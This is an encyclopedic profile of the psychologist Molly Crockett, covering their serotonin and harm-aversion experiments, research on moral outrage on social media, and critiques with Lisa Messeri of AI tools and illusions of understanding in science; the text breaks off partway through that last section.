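# Molly Crockett: from moral psychology to the study of AI in science

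## Training and early experiments on fairness and harm, to 2017

M. J. (Molly) Crockett is a professor of psychology at Princeton University, with a joint appointment in its University Center for Human Values. Their earlier work is on moral cognition, the mental processes by which people judge right and wrong and decide whether to help, harm, punish or trust. Since 2023 they have also written about artificial intelligence in science, mostly with the anthropologist Lisa Messeri. Crockett and Messeri argue that AI can lead scientists to produce more and understand less. Their argument covers machine learning, which refers to computer methods that learn patterns from data and use them to classify or predict, and large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt.

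The Crockett Lab website lists a BSc in psychobiology from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) and a PhD in experimental psychology from the University of Cambridge, where Crockett worked with the neuroscientist Trevor Robbins. Crockett then worked with economists and neuroscientists at the University of Zürich and University College London (UCL) on a postdoctoral fellowship from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. By late 2014 Crockett was at the University of Oxford, where they became an associate professor and a fellow of Jesus College. Their experiments in these years combined drugs and brain scans from neuroscience with games for real money from economics.

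### Serotonin and unfair offers

Serotonin is a neurotransmitter, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal to one another. Low serotonin tends to go with impulsive aggression, but to test whether serotonin plays a causal role, researchers have to change it experimentally. They can lower it for a while with a drink of amino acids that leaves out tryptophan, the amino acid from food that the body uses to make serotonin. This method is called acute tryptophan depletion. They can also make serotonin act for longer by giving citalopram, a common antidepressant that stops nerve cells from taking serotonin back up after they release it.

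Crockett used the drink in *Serotonin Modulates Behavioral Reactions to Unfairness*, published in *Science* in June 2008. Twenty healthy volunteers played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything, yet responders tend to refuse offers below 20 to 30% of the total. Each volunteer played responder in two sessions, once after the depletion drink and once after a placebo, without knowing which was which. The offers were 45%, 30% or 20% of the stake, and the team also varied the size of the stake to separate the fairness of an offer from the amount of cash. Cressey, in *Brain chemical serotonin helps us tolerate foul play*, illustrated the difference with an offer of 6 out of 13, which most people would take, and an offer of 6 out of 30.

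Depletion made the volunteers refuse more often, but only when the offer was unfair. They rejected 67% of the 20% offers on placebo and 82% after depletion, according to Scientific American's *Is That Your Final Offer?*. The team could rule out some other explanations because depletion did not change the volunteers' mood, the sums they named as fair, or their performance on a standard test of holding back a response. It seems to have made them react more harshly to unfair offers without changing what they considered fair. A computer made the offers, though the volunteers did not know this, according to NEJM Clinician.

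Later studies partially support this result. Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021), in *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity*, used a different game and again found that depleted players were more willing to respond to expected aggression with aggression. But adding tryptophan has not produced the opposite effect. Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015), in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, tested 47 people before and after six days of extra tryptophan or placebo. They found no significant effect on ultimatum game choices, and the trend was the opposite of what they expected.

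### Citalopram and moral dilemmas

A responder who refuses an unfair offer upholds a norm of fairness and also takes money away from the other player. The 2008 data could not show which of these serotonin had affected. Crockett's team then raised serotonin with citalopram and added a test of moral judgment in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010). They compared citalopram with a placebo and a control drug. Healthy volunteers judged dilemmas in which someone could save several lives by killing an innocent person, and they played the ultimatum game again.

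Volunteers on citalopram were more likely to judge the harmful act forbidden, but only where the harm was "emotionally salient" (abstract reposted by MindBlog, 2010). The usual example is the footbridge case, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push a man into its path. Citalopram also made people less likely to reject unfair offers. Both effects were stronger in people who scored high on empathy. Crockett and their co-authors explained both effects through harm aversion, which is how much a person will give up to avoid causing pain. In their account, the drug made people more reluctant to hurt anyone, whether by pushing a man off a bridge or by costing another player money.

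The authors called the effect prosocial, and philosophers who were debating whether drugs could improve people morally took an interest. The word is contestable, because someone who thinks it right to sacrifice one life for five will see a drug that blocks that choice as making people worse. *Normal Human Variation* describes the reaction of the philosopher John Harris, who, with Sarah Chan, held that education, example and moral reasoning remain more reliable than any pill. Results from other games gave some support to the prosocial reading. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reviewed one study in which two weeks of citalopram made people less self-interested in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and another in which depletion reduced cooperation. But trolley dilemmas are hypothetical, and what people say about them may not predict what they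 would do.

### Money for shocks

In *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making* (2014), Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues then measured how much money people would forgo to spare a stranger a real, painful electric shock, and how much they would forgo to spare themselves.

Eighty pairs of adults took part. The experimenters randomly made one member of each pair the "decider" and the other the "receiver", and neither knew who the other was. They set the shocks at each person's pain threshold, so that they hurt mildly, and told the deciders that they had done the same for the receivers. Each decider then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices between less money with fewer shocks and more money with more shocks. The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* gives the example of 7 shocks for £10 or 10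 shocks for £15. The shocks would go to the decider in half the choices and to the receiver in the other half, but the money would always go to the decider. The deciders knew that their choices would stay secret. At the end the experimenters carried out one of the choices, so any of them could have real consequences.

On average, people gave up 20p per shock to spare themselves and 40p per shock to spare the stranger. They wanted 30p for each extra shock to themselves and 50p for each extra shock to the stranger. In an example from PsyPost's *Most people would rather harm themselves than others for profit* (2014), 20 extra shocks would require £6 if the decider took them and £10 if the stranger did. Crockett and colleagues called this pattern "hyperaltruistic". It was surprising because theories of altruism had held that people care about others to some extent, but never more than about themselves.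 The paper won the 2015 Einhorn Award of the Society for Judgment and Decision-Making, according to the Crockett Lab's *key publications*.

These figures are only limited evidence of kindness. The average decider was still willing to have a stranger shocked for 50p per shock. When the same people could give some of their winnings to charity, they gave 20%.

To get from 150 or so choices to a measure of each person's harm aversion, the team fitted a model. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, set it out in a simple form. The value of the more harmful option is

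V = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs is the number of extra shocks, and κ (kappa) is harm aversion, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 the person ignores pain and takes any profit. Close to 1 they will pay almost anything to avoid a single shock. Each person has one κ for their own pain and another for the stranger's. People are not perfectly consistent, so a second equation turns the value into a probability of choosing the harmful option:

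P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βV))

A larger β means more consistent choices. When V is zero, the person is indifferent and P is one half. This happens when the money per extra shock equals κ/(1 − κ), which is the person's price for a shock.

A person with the average prices for adding shocks, 30p for their own and 50p for a stranger's, has a κ of 3/13 (about 0.23) for themselves and 1/3 for the stranger, counting money in pounds. Suppose they choose between 7 shocks with £10 and 10 shocks with £11.20. The second option adds £1.20 for three more shocks, or 40p each. If the shocks are their own, V = 10/13 × 1.20 − 3/13 × 3, which is about 0.23, so they lean towards the money. If the shocks are the stranger's, V = 2/3 × 1.20 − 1/3 × 3 = −0.20, so they lean against it. With β at 5, they would take the money 76% of the time when the shocks are their own and 27% when they are the stranger's. With β at 1, the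 same preferences would barely affect their choices, and the figures would be 56% and 45%.

The full model has one more parameter, λ (lambda). *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) gives the formula as V = (1 − κ)LₘΔm − κLₛΔs. Δm and Δs are changes in money and shocks from a default option, and can be negative. The two L terms equal 1 for gains (more money, fewer shocks) and λ for losses (less money, more shocks). If λ is above 1, losses count more than gains, and people will ask more to add a shock than they would pay to remove one. The 2014 averages show this gap, with 30p to add a shock and 20p to remove one for oneself, and 50p and 40p for the stranger. Without λ, an ordinary dislike of losses could be mistaken for a dislike of causing pain.

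### Drugs and brain scans on the same task

The 2015 paper reported two drug studies using the new task. In one, 89 volunteers took either citalopram or a placebo. In the other, 86 took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises levels of dopamine, a neurotransmitter that plays a large part in reward. Citalopram raised the price volunteers put on a shock from 35p to 60p for themselves and from 44p to 73p for the stranger. The increase was larger in people who received more of the drug for their body weight. Citalopram did not change how much the shocks hurt.

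Citalopram increased people's aversion to their own pain as much as their aversion to other people's pain, so Crockett and colleagues concluded that serotonin affects how people weigh bad outcomes against good ones in general, rather than concern for others specifically. For the 2010 result, this means that "prosocial" describes how people behaved in the games better than it describes what the drug does.

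Levodopa barely changed the price people put on pain overall, but it reduced the difference between the price they put on their own pain and on a stranger's. People on it chose to give the receiver about ten more shocks over the whole experiment. This is the weaker finding, because the difference between the two drugs' effects on hyperaltruism was not statistically significant (p = 0.152).

Because κ is an exchange rate between money and pain, a high κ for strangers might mean that their pain weighs more, or that money earned by hurting them is worth less. The 2017 brain-imaging study in *Nature Neuroscience* tried to distinguish these explanations, which κ alone cannot do. The team scanned people as they made their choices and analyzed data from 28 of them. In the more hyperaltruistic people, the dorsal striatum, a region that responds to reward, responded less to money from shocking the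 stranger than to money from shocking themselves. The team found no brain region where the response to the stranger's pain, relative to one's own, tracked hyperaltruism in this way. Yu and colleagues took this as strong evidence that people devalue ill-gotten gains, which seems to overstate what a correlation across 28 people can show. Inverse also pointed out that the pattern appeared only in people with stronger moral preferences.

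### Small samples and later tests

Siegel, Crockett and Dolan (2017), in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences*, calculated that they needed at least 34 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect. The 2008 study had only 20 and the scanning study 28, and finding a moderate correlation between individuals takes more people than comparing two conditions does. The evidence from the 2014 experiment is stronger, because it had 80 deciders and its main result has been replicated several times. The result appeared in both placebo groups of the 2015 drug study, though the gap between self and stranger was smaller there, about 10p a shock, and the statistical evidence was modest (p = 0.043 and p = 0.023).

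A separate group in California ran a more informative test. In *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017) noted that the decider always gets the money in Crockett's task. They had 63 people accept or reject offers of money in exchange for shocks, and varied who got the money and who got the shocks. When the money was their own, people accepted fewer offers if a stranger would take the shocks than if they would take them themselves, which replicates the 2014 result. But they accepted the fewest offers of all when they would take the shocks and the stranger would get the money. The people who were most careful with a stranger's pain were no more willing than others to suffer for a stranger's profit. Across the whole experiment, participants ended up with more money and less pain than the other person, a pattern Volz and colleagues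 called "egoistically biased altruism".

The 2014 finding is solid, but it is about profiting from someone else's pain, so "people put others first" is too broad a summary. The Volz data also bear on the scanning study. People accepted about as many offers when the stranger got both the shocks and the money as when the stranger got the shocks and the participants kept the money. If hyperaltruism came mainly from a distaste for tainted profit, one would expect those two cases to differ. The result fits the devaluation account poorly but doesn't refute it, because the comparison was close to significance (p = 0.06).

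Results also varied with the format of the experiment. *Social redistribution of pain and money* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2015), which Crockett co-authored, let people reallocate pain between themselves and someone else, and on average they aimed for equal shares. Hyperaltruism also has possible explanations other than people caring more for strangers than for themselves. Deciders cannot feel what a shock is like for the receiver, so they may err on the side of caution. That would fit the finding that people took longer over choices about the stranger, and that the most altruistic took longest. Deciders may also dread guilt or blame, even when they choose in private.

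A remaining concern is that choosing between pence and shocks, alone at a computer, is very different from making moral decisions in everyday life. The 2014 team did make the stakes real. This matters because FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, had predicted for a similar task that a real profit would override the scruples people express when the choice is imaginary. In a later online version, reported by Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues (2020) in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, participants chose the less harmful option more often for a stranger (46% of trials) than for themselves (37%). This is weaker support than it seems, because both the shocks and the money were hypothetical. Crockett would later criticize computerized tasks of this general kind, including those used in their own field.

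### "Beware neuro-bunk"

Crockett has sometimes described these results boldly in public. They told the interview series Why Are We Here? that people's values shift as their brain chemistry shifts, a broad claim to base on single doses and laboratory choices. They were more careful about what the research might lead to. In 2017, when they were new to Yale, they told the Yale Daily News that morality pills were not imminent and might never be possible, because drugs are blunt tools for something as complicated as moral cognition.

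That caution goes back at least to a 2012 TED talk called "Beware neuro-bunk". Crockett objected to advertisers and journalists using brain science to sell things that the evidence does not support, and cited coverage of Crockett's own tryptophan research as one example. Volunteers in that research had swallowed an unpleasant amino acid drink, but journalists wrote headlines recommending cheese sandwiches and chocolate. Crockett also objected to inferring a feeling directly from a brain scan, as when a commentator took activity in one region, the insula, as proof that people love their iPhones. The insula becomes active in many situations, including unpleasant ones, so its activity alone is not enough to identify love. Crockett advised anyone offered a product with a brain on the label to ask for the evidence.

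## Moral outrage on social media, and the posts at Yale and Princeton, 2017 to 2024

Crockett began studying outrage on social media at about the time they left Oxford for Yale. The Oxford Martin School's *'Moral outrage in the digital age' with Prof Molly Crockett* (2017) still lists them at Oxford in May of that year. Later in 2017 they became an assistant professor of psychology at Yale. In Thrive Global's *A Yale Neuroscientist on Outrage in the Social Media Age*, they say they took up the subject because they had noticed that they were spending more time online and feeling more outraged, without quite intending either, and wanted to understand why.

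Crockett became an associate professor at Yale and joined Princeton in 2022, according to Princeton University's *Crockett, Seung, win major prizes from National Academy of Sciences* (2026). They became a full professor in 2025 or very early in 2026, because the podcast Mind & Life (2025) introduced them as an associate professor that January and Princeton called them a professor a year later. Crockett also directs the Future Values Initiative at Princeton's University Center for Human Values, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *M. J. Crockett*.

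Crockett received the Association for Psychological Science's 2019 Janet Taylor Spence Award for transformative early-career contributions. In 2026 Crockett received one of the two Troland Research Awards that the US National Academy of Sciences gives each year. The $75,000 award recognizes unusual achievement in experimental psychology by early-career researchers, preferably aged 45 or younger. The academy cited Crockett's work on how learning and decision processes contribute to moral behavior, and on how social media "can exploit these processes to erode trust in communities".

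### What sets off outrage, and what it costs and earns

Moral outrage is anger at a perceived moral violation, often expressed as blame or a call for punishment. It can help people cooperate by holding wrongdoers to account, but it can also feed feuds. In *Moral outrage in the digital age*, a short comment in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Crockett (2017) argued that online platforms may change what triggers outrage, as well as the drawbacks and benefits of expressing it.

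The argument about triggers starts from gossip, which people used before the internet to learn whom they could trust in their own community. Online platforms make money from attention, so their algorithms promote whatever people are most likely to share, whether or not it is useful or true. People tend to share things that outrage them. Crockett suggested that this competition for attention favors "supernormal" triggers, which are more infuriating than the wrongs most people meet in daily life. *Moral outrage in the digital age* cites evidence that people are more outraged by immoral acts they come across online than by those they meet in person or in traditional media.

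Expressing outrage in person can be awkward and sometimes dangerous. In Big Think's *What Does Your Level of Moral Outrage Tell Others About You?*, Crockett recalled people who died after confronting a man shouting racist remarks on a train in Portland. Crockett argued that social media reduces the awkwardness and danger and increases the benefits, which include likes and shares. These arrive unpredictably, and in The Christian Science Monitor's *How digital media fuels moral outrage*, Crockett pointed out that unpredictable rewards are especially good at forming habits. Some people might therefore express outrage with little thought.

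In 2017 most of this was conjecture. Crockett left open whether constant exposure would wear out people's outrage or venting it would make them angrier. In *Things we know about media and morality*, ten communication researchers, including Huskey and Bowman, welcomed the topic but pointed to a large body of research in their own field that could refine the model. Spring and fellow psychologists argued that outrage has an upside because it can rally people to a cause. In *How Effective Is Online Outrage?*, Brady and Crockett agreed that it can, but thought online outrage did more harm than good because it might make collective action less effective and drive people out of public debate.

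### A classifier for outrage

To test the idea about likes, Crockett's lab had to find outrage in millions of tweets, far more than people could read. William Brady, then a postdoctoral researcher in the lab, led the work. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues built a machine-learning program, the Digital Outrage Classifier, which they describe in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*.

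They began with 16,000 tweets about the 2018 hearings to confirm Brett Kavanaugh to the US Supreme Court, which angered both liberals and conservatives. Five liberals and five conservatives labeled each tweet. They counted a tweet as outrage if the writer seemed to feel an emotion such as anger, disgust or contempt at a violation of their own morals, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. The annotators agreed well, and their pooled ratings had a reliability of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Trained experts then labeled 10,000 more tweets about four other controversies, so that the program would not learn only the vocabulary of the Kavanaugh hearings.

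The program turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects how people use that word. A neural network then processes the words in order and classifies the tweet as outrage or not. The team repeatedly trained the program on four fifths of the labeled tweets and tested it on the rest. It matched the human label 75% of the time. A program that labeled every tweet "no outrage" would have matched about 56% of the time.

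In a second check, the team replaced one of eight expert annotators with the program, and the group's reliability hardly changed (0.87 instead of 0.88). This is limited evidence of the program's accuracy, because the other seven annotators were still human. By a rough calculation, a program that labeled tweets at random would have lowered the figure only to about 0.82. In a third check, the team tested whether the program merely detected negativity. Its labels correlated only weakly (0.11) with those of a standard program for negative sentiment.

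An error rate of one in four is tolerable for comparing large numbers of tweets, but not for judging a single tweet or person. Brady and colleagues advise anyone using the classifier on new material to validate it again first, since they trained it on American political arguments on Twitter. Crockett has since said that their unease about AI grew out of using machine learning in their own research.

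### Learning from likes and shares

The team applied the classifier to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. About half had tweeted about Kavanaugh. The others, who were less political, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. The team tested whether people who got more likes and shares for outrage one day would express more of it the next. The team adjusted for how much each person tweeted, how many followers they had, the feedback on their other tweets and their outrage over the past week.

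When feedback on outrage doubled, say from 5 likes and shares to 10, outrage rose by only 2 to 3% the next day. Brady and colleagues argue that these increases could add up over time and across a network, which is plausible but an extrapolation. The effect was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, as expected if they had already learned what their followers liked. General negativity followed the same pattern only in the Kavanaugh group, and more weakly.

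People in more ideologically extreme networks also expressed more outrage, whatever their own politics, and their outrage depended less on likes. The team took this as a sign that people learn from watching others as well as from feedback. They could not measure outrage across the roughly 27 million accounts in these networks, so they used political extremity as a stand-in. The data were also observational, so they cannot establish cause. People who are already angry may choose to follow extreme accounts.

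Two experiments, with 120 people each, tested for a causal effect. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a made-up network. Half saw a feed in which three quarters of the tweets expressed outrage, and the rest saw a feed with no outrage. They then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral tweet to repost, and saw how many likes each repost got. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes in both groups. On the first choice, before any feedback, people who had seen the outraged feed favored outraged tweets by about 5 to 1, while those who had seen the neutral feed favored neutral tweets by 1.7 to 1. Both groups then chose outraged tweets more often as the likes came in, and the increase was larger in the group with the neutral feed.

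In the second experiment, people rewarded for choosing neutral tweets learned to choose those too. This suggests that likes increase outrage online only if angry posts get more of them, which earlier research on Twitter suggests they do.

These experiments show that feedback can change what people post, but they don't measure how large the effect is on a real platform. Participants knew they could earn a bonus for collecting likes and were instructed to learn the network's preferences. All participants in the first experiment were liberals. Crockett put the conclusion more strongly in the British Psychological Society's *"Liking" outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, calling the amplification of outrage "a clear consequence of social media's business model". The study did not examine the algorithms that rank posts, so that claim depends on other evidence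 that outrage increases engagement, which in turn increases profit.

### Overestimating other people's outrage

The classifier detects what people write, which may differ from what they feel. If people post more outrage than they feel, their readers may overestimate how angry everyone is. Brady, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023).

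The team asked people who had just tweeted about American politics how outraged they had felt. It sent the question within 15 minutes of the tweet, according to MediaPost's *Those Twitter Tantrums?*. Other people then read the tweets and estimated the authors' outrage. Dolan (2023) reports 333 authors and 650 observers in *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*. On average, the observers thought the authors were more outraged than the authors said they were. They did not overestimate happiness in the same way, so the result is not just a general tendency to exaggerate other people's emotions. People who used social media more to learn about politics overestimated outrage more.

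All this assumes that the authors reported their feelings accurately. Some may have calmed down within those few minutes, or preferred to seem calm when a researcher asked. The people who replied may also have been calmer than those who did not.

In the later experiments, described in Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), participants read artificial newsfeeds, some made up of tweets by people whose outrage earlier readers had greatly overestimated. Participants who saw these feeds thought the whole network was angrier. They also thought its members disliked the other side more, held more extreme views and would find outrage more appropriate. The inferences about hostility and extremism are the more useful finding, since it is not very surprising that angry-looking tweets make a group look angry. Goldenberg and Willer suggested in *Amplification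 of emotion on social media* that if people conform to an exaggerated idea of how angry their group is, they will express more anger, which others may then exaggerate again.

In *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*, Carriere (2026) reanalyzed the original data and reproduced all the reported effects after correcting an error that had duplicated some observations in the first three studies. In the newsfeed experiment, the two groups' ratings of collective outrage differed by 2.09 to 2.51 (95% confidence interval). The reanalysis does not show whether a new sample would give the same result.

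### Outrage and misinformation

*Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, the largest of the three projects, appeared in *Science* in November 2024. Its first author was Killian McLoughlin, a doctoral student of Crockett's. McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024) combined eight observational studies, covering 1,063,298 links on Facebook and 44,529 tweets, with two experiments on 1,475 people. The observational studies treated a link as misinformation if it came from a site that professional raters considered unreliable. This makes it possible to study a million links, but it misclassifies true stories from unreliable sites and false stories from reliable ones.

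Links from unreliable sites drew more outrage than links from trustworthy sites in all eight studies, across platforms, periods and ways of rating sites. On Facebook, where the measure was the number of Anger reactions, the average coefficient was 1.79. On Twitter, the odds that a reply contained outrage were 1.35 to 2.66 times as high for unreliable sites as for trustworthy ones.

The evidence on spreading is more mixed. Posts that drew outrage got more shares, but this was true of trustworthy news as well. On Facebook the relationship was slightly stronger for misinformation (average coefficients of 0.59 and 0.52). The Twitter results, given here as odds ratios, did not agree with one another:

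| Twitter data | Outrage and sharing, trustworthy sites | Outrage and sharing, misinformation sites |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, articles posted by a Russian disinformation agency | 2.42 | 3.31 |
| 2020–21, sites that the agency had used | 5.39 | 9.05 |
| 2020–21, both kinds of link posted by the same users | 10.15 | 6.89 |

The relationship was weaker for misinformation in the last comparison, which controls best for audience because the same people posted both kinds of link. This fits poorly with the paper's summary that outrage helps misinformation spread "at least as strongly" as trustworthy news. A critical letter, *Outrage is motivated and nuanced*, made a similar point about the inconsistent results. It also objected to the word "exploits", which makes outrage sound passive when people can use it deliberately and for good ends.

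Sharing may also cause outrage, since a tweet that reaches more people has more chances to anger someone. *Moral Panics on Social Media Are Driven by Virality*, by a different team, reports five experiments with 1,499 people in which signs that a post had gone viral made people express more outrage at it. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) summarizes that work in *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics, according to new study*. Correlations between outrage and shares probably reflect influence in both directions.

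McLoughlin and colleagues' first experiment avoids this problem because the researchers chose the headlines. The 730 participants said they were more likely to share headlines that provoked outrage (an effect of 0.25), and the effect was equally strong for true and false headlines. The experiment did not measure actual sharing.

McLoughlin and colleagues also argue that outraged people care less about accuracy when they share. On Facebook, links with more Anger reactions had more shares from people who had not opened them. But the researchers found similar effects for every other emotional reaction, so the pattern seems to reflect emotion in general. In the second experiment, 745 people rated how accurate headlines were, and outrage did not significantly change how well they told true from false. The estimate was too imprecise to settle the question, with a confidence interval from −0.38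 to 0.68, when the average gap in perceived accuracy between true and false headlines was only 0.65. If people do share outrageous stories for reasons other than accuracy, such as showing loyalty to their side, then reminding them to check the facts may not help much.

### How much is due to the platforms?

Research on political hostility, which overlaps with outrage but is distinct from it, suggests that platforms are not the only cause. Rasmussen and Petersen (2023), in *The event-driven nature of online political hostility*, traced all the major shifts in hostility on American Twitter during the 2020 election year to offline events. A 2026 cross-country survey, *Social media users experience more political hostility*, found that the same status-driven people are hostile online and face to face, and that online hostility is worse in less equal and less democratic countries. The survey was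 descriptive, so it does not establish what causes these patterns.

Neither result rules out the kind of learning that Crockett's lab studied. Platforms could amplify anger that begins elsewhere, and Rasmussen and Petersen found that the most hostile and politically uniform Twitter networks magnified the effect of offline events. But their results make it unlikely that likes and shares explain the big swings in online hostility, and an effect of 2 to 3% a day gives no reason to expect that they would.

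## Working with Lisa Messeri on AI in science, 2023 to 2024

Crockett began writing about AI in science with Lisa Messeri, a sociocultural anthropologist at Yale. Messeri works in science and technology studies, which examines how social, political and economic conditions shape science and technology.

Crockett and Messeri explained how they came to the subject in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*. They had been talking for years and had started sending each other examples of grand promises about what AI would do for research. Crockett's doubts had begun with the lab's work on outrage. Messeri said they decided they had to write something when they saw claims that LLMs could replace human participants in studies. Their first joint publication on AI, however, was about using it to predict which studies would replicate.

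### Predicting which studies will replicate

A finding replicates if researchers repeat the study with new data and get a similar result. Many findings in psychology have failed to replicate. Each attempt takes an average of 300 days, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*. Wu, Yang and Uzzi (2023) proposed a faster way to estimate replicability in *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers*. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on January 30, 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Papers that get more media coverage 'less likely to replicate'* (2023).

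Wu and colleagues started with 388 papers whose findings other researchers had tried to replicate. They removed details such as sample sizes and p values, then converted the remaining text into numbers based on how often each word appeared and which other words usually appear near it. They used these numbers to train a machine-learning program to distinguish papers that had replicated from those that had not. The team ran it on 14,126 papers from six leading psychology journals and gave each a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.42, which they interpreted as a 42% chance of replicating. In Kellogg Insight's *How AI Can Help Researchers Navigate the "Replication Crisis"* (2023), Uzzi described the tool as about as accurate as the pooled bets of a large group of experts, at a small fraction of the cost, and recommended it to scientists, funding agencies and the public.

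Crockett and Messeri objected in a letter to PNAS that August, *The limitations of machine learning models for predicting scientific replicability* (2023). They wrote it with Xuechunzi Bai, a doctoral student in psychology at Princeton, and the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. Kapoor and Narayanan summarized the objections in *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* on AI Snake Oil. A sample of 388 papers is very small for training such a model. The 14,000 papers also came from a different mix of journals and subfields than the sample, and machine-learning models can become much less accurate when new data differ even slightly from their training data. The model also relied on superficial features of the text, so if funders started using the scores, researchers could raise theirs by changing their writing style without doing better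 research.

The last objection is a good reason not to use the scores to award grants, but it doesn't apply to the survey of past papers, since nobody writing in 2005 was trying to score well on the model. The survey's reliability depends on whether the 388 papers resemble the other 14,000. AI Snake Oil notes that Wu and colleagues trained the model on one subfield and tested it on another, but replies that researchers had chosen all 388 papers as important enough to replicate, unlike most papers.

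In a second letter, *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers*, Mottelson and Kontogiorgos (2023) tried to rebuild the model. They found 37 duplicate entries among the 388 papers and three papers with contradictory labels. When they removed these and adjusted the settings, accuracy was 70%, slightly above the original 68%, so the duplicates do not explain the model's success. Their more damaging finding was that 75 of 220 linguistic features, such as the number of nouns, correlated significantly with the model's scores, when chance alone would produce about 11. Only five remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Still, if the model is partly detecting writing style, and style varies between subfields, its rankings of subfields are doubtful.

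The original team, Wu, Yang and Uzzi, answered both letters in *Reply to Crockett et al. and Mottelson and Kontogiorgos* (2023). Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the reply did not address the substance of their points. They also said the team had mistaken a citation of Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology: Abolitionist Tools for the New Jim Code* for a citation of a Jim Crow law.

Later tests have been larger. SCORE, a program funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, had three teams build automated systems for judging research claims. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, report that the systems failed to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that did not. The test was somewhat harsh, because the teams had designed the systems to predict what human experts would say. The experts' own forecasts,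 collected by two methods, were right 76% and 78% of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

The center then ran a public competition in three rounds. It gave each team a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability that a claim would replicate and the outcome (1 if it replicated, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. An 80% prediction scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. A team that answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

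No team scored below 0.25 in the first round, but all 15 did in the second. In the third, 8 of 15 did, according to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*. In that round, 61% of the models' highest-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of their lowest-rated claims, though these figures are rough because there were only 41 claims. The organizers wanted scores consistently below 0.20 before they would consider automated prediction a viable way to evaluate research, according to the Center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results*.

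These results support the letter's caution about using such scores to make decisions. But Kapoor and Narayanan also doubted that machine learning would ever be good enough for this, and the last two rounds make it less certain that they were right.

### Four visions of AI

By the time the letter appeared, Messeri and Crockett had submitted a longer paper to *Nature*, which published it in March 2024. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) reviewed recent publications about what AI could do for science and sorted the proposals into four "visions": Oracle, Surrogate, Quant and Arbiter. Many of the proposals were hopes rather than working tools.

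Suppose a team of psychologists wants to know what makes people forgive a friend who has broken a promise. There are thousands of papers on forgiveness, more than anyone could read. An AI Oracle would summarize them and suggest hypotheses, such as that people forgive more readily when an apology mentions the harm done. The team would then need participants, who are expensive and slow to recruit. Instead, it would use an AI Surrogate, prompting an LLM to answer as thousands of different people might. (In other sciences, Surrogates would generate artificial medical images or simulate the structure of the universe.) An AI Quant would sort the thousands of written answers and build a model that predicts who forgives. When the team submitted its paper, the journal would use an AI Arbiter to judge its quality and its chances of replicating, as Wu and colleagues' model was meant to do.

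Each tool also increases demand for the others. Surrogates produce more data than people can analyze without Quants, and the many papers that result require Arbiters to review them and Oracles to summarize them.

### Why scientists might trust these tools

Nobody can check everything they rely on, so scientists depend on what other people know. Messeri and Crockett call a group that shares knowledge this way a "community of knowledge". Such a community works only if its members trust the right sources, and Messeri and Crockett worry that scientists will admit AI to it too easily.

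Crockett and Messeri cite experiments in which people trusted AI more for tasks that seem objective, that call for deliberation rather than intuition, or where human bias would be a problem. People also relied on it more when they were overworked or the task was difficult. These conditions describe scientific research fairly well. Other experiments found that people prefer simple, broad and quantitative explanations, which AI tools tend to supply. Enthusiasts describe the tools as tireless partners without human biases, which makes them sound more credible than a human colleague.

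Applying the results of these experiments to scientists is an inference. A psychologist may trust an algorithm with an unfamiliar task and still be suspicious of one that analyzes their own data. Messeri and Crockett say it is an open question whether expertise in a field protects people, and they cite evidence that people trust AI more outside their own area. If so, the danger is greatest when a team uses AI to fill a gap in its knowledge, because nobody there can tell when the output is wrong.

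### Three illusions and two monocultures

An illusion of understanding is the belief that one understands something better than one does. Messeri and Crockett describe three that AI could encourage.

People think they can explain how things work in more detail than they can, an established finding in psychology called the illusion of explanatory depth. In one experiment, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon felt that they understood it better themselves, even though nobody had explained it to them. In other experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated what they knew because they confused having access to information with knowing it. Students who answered test questions with help from AI made a similar mistake.

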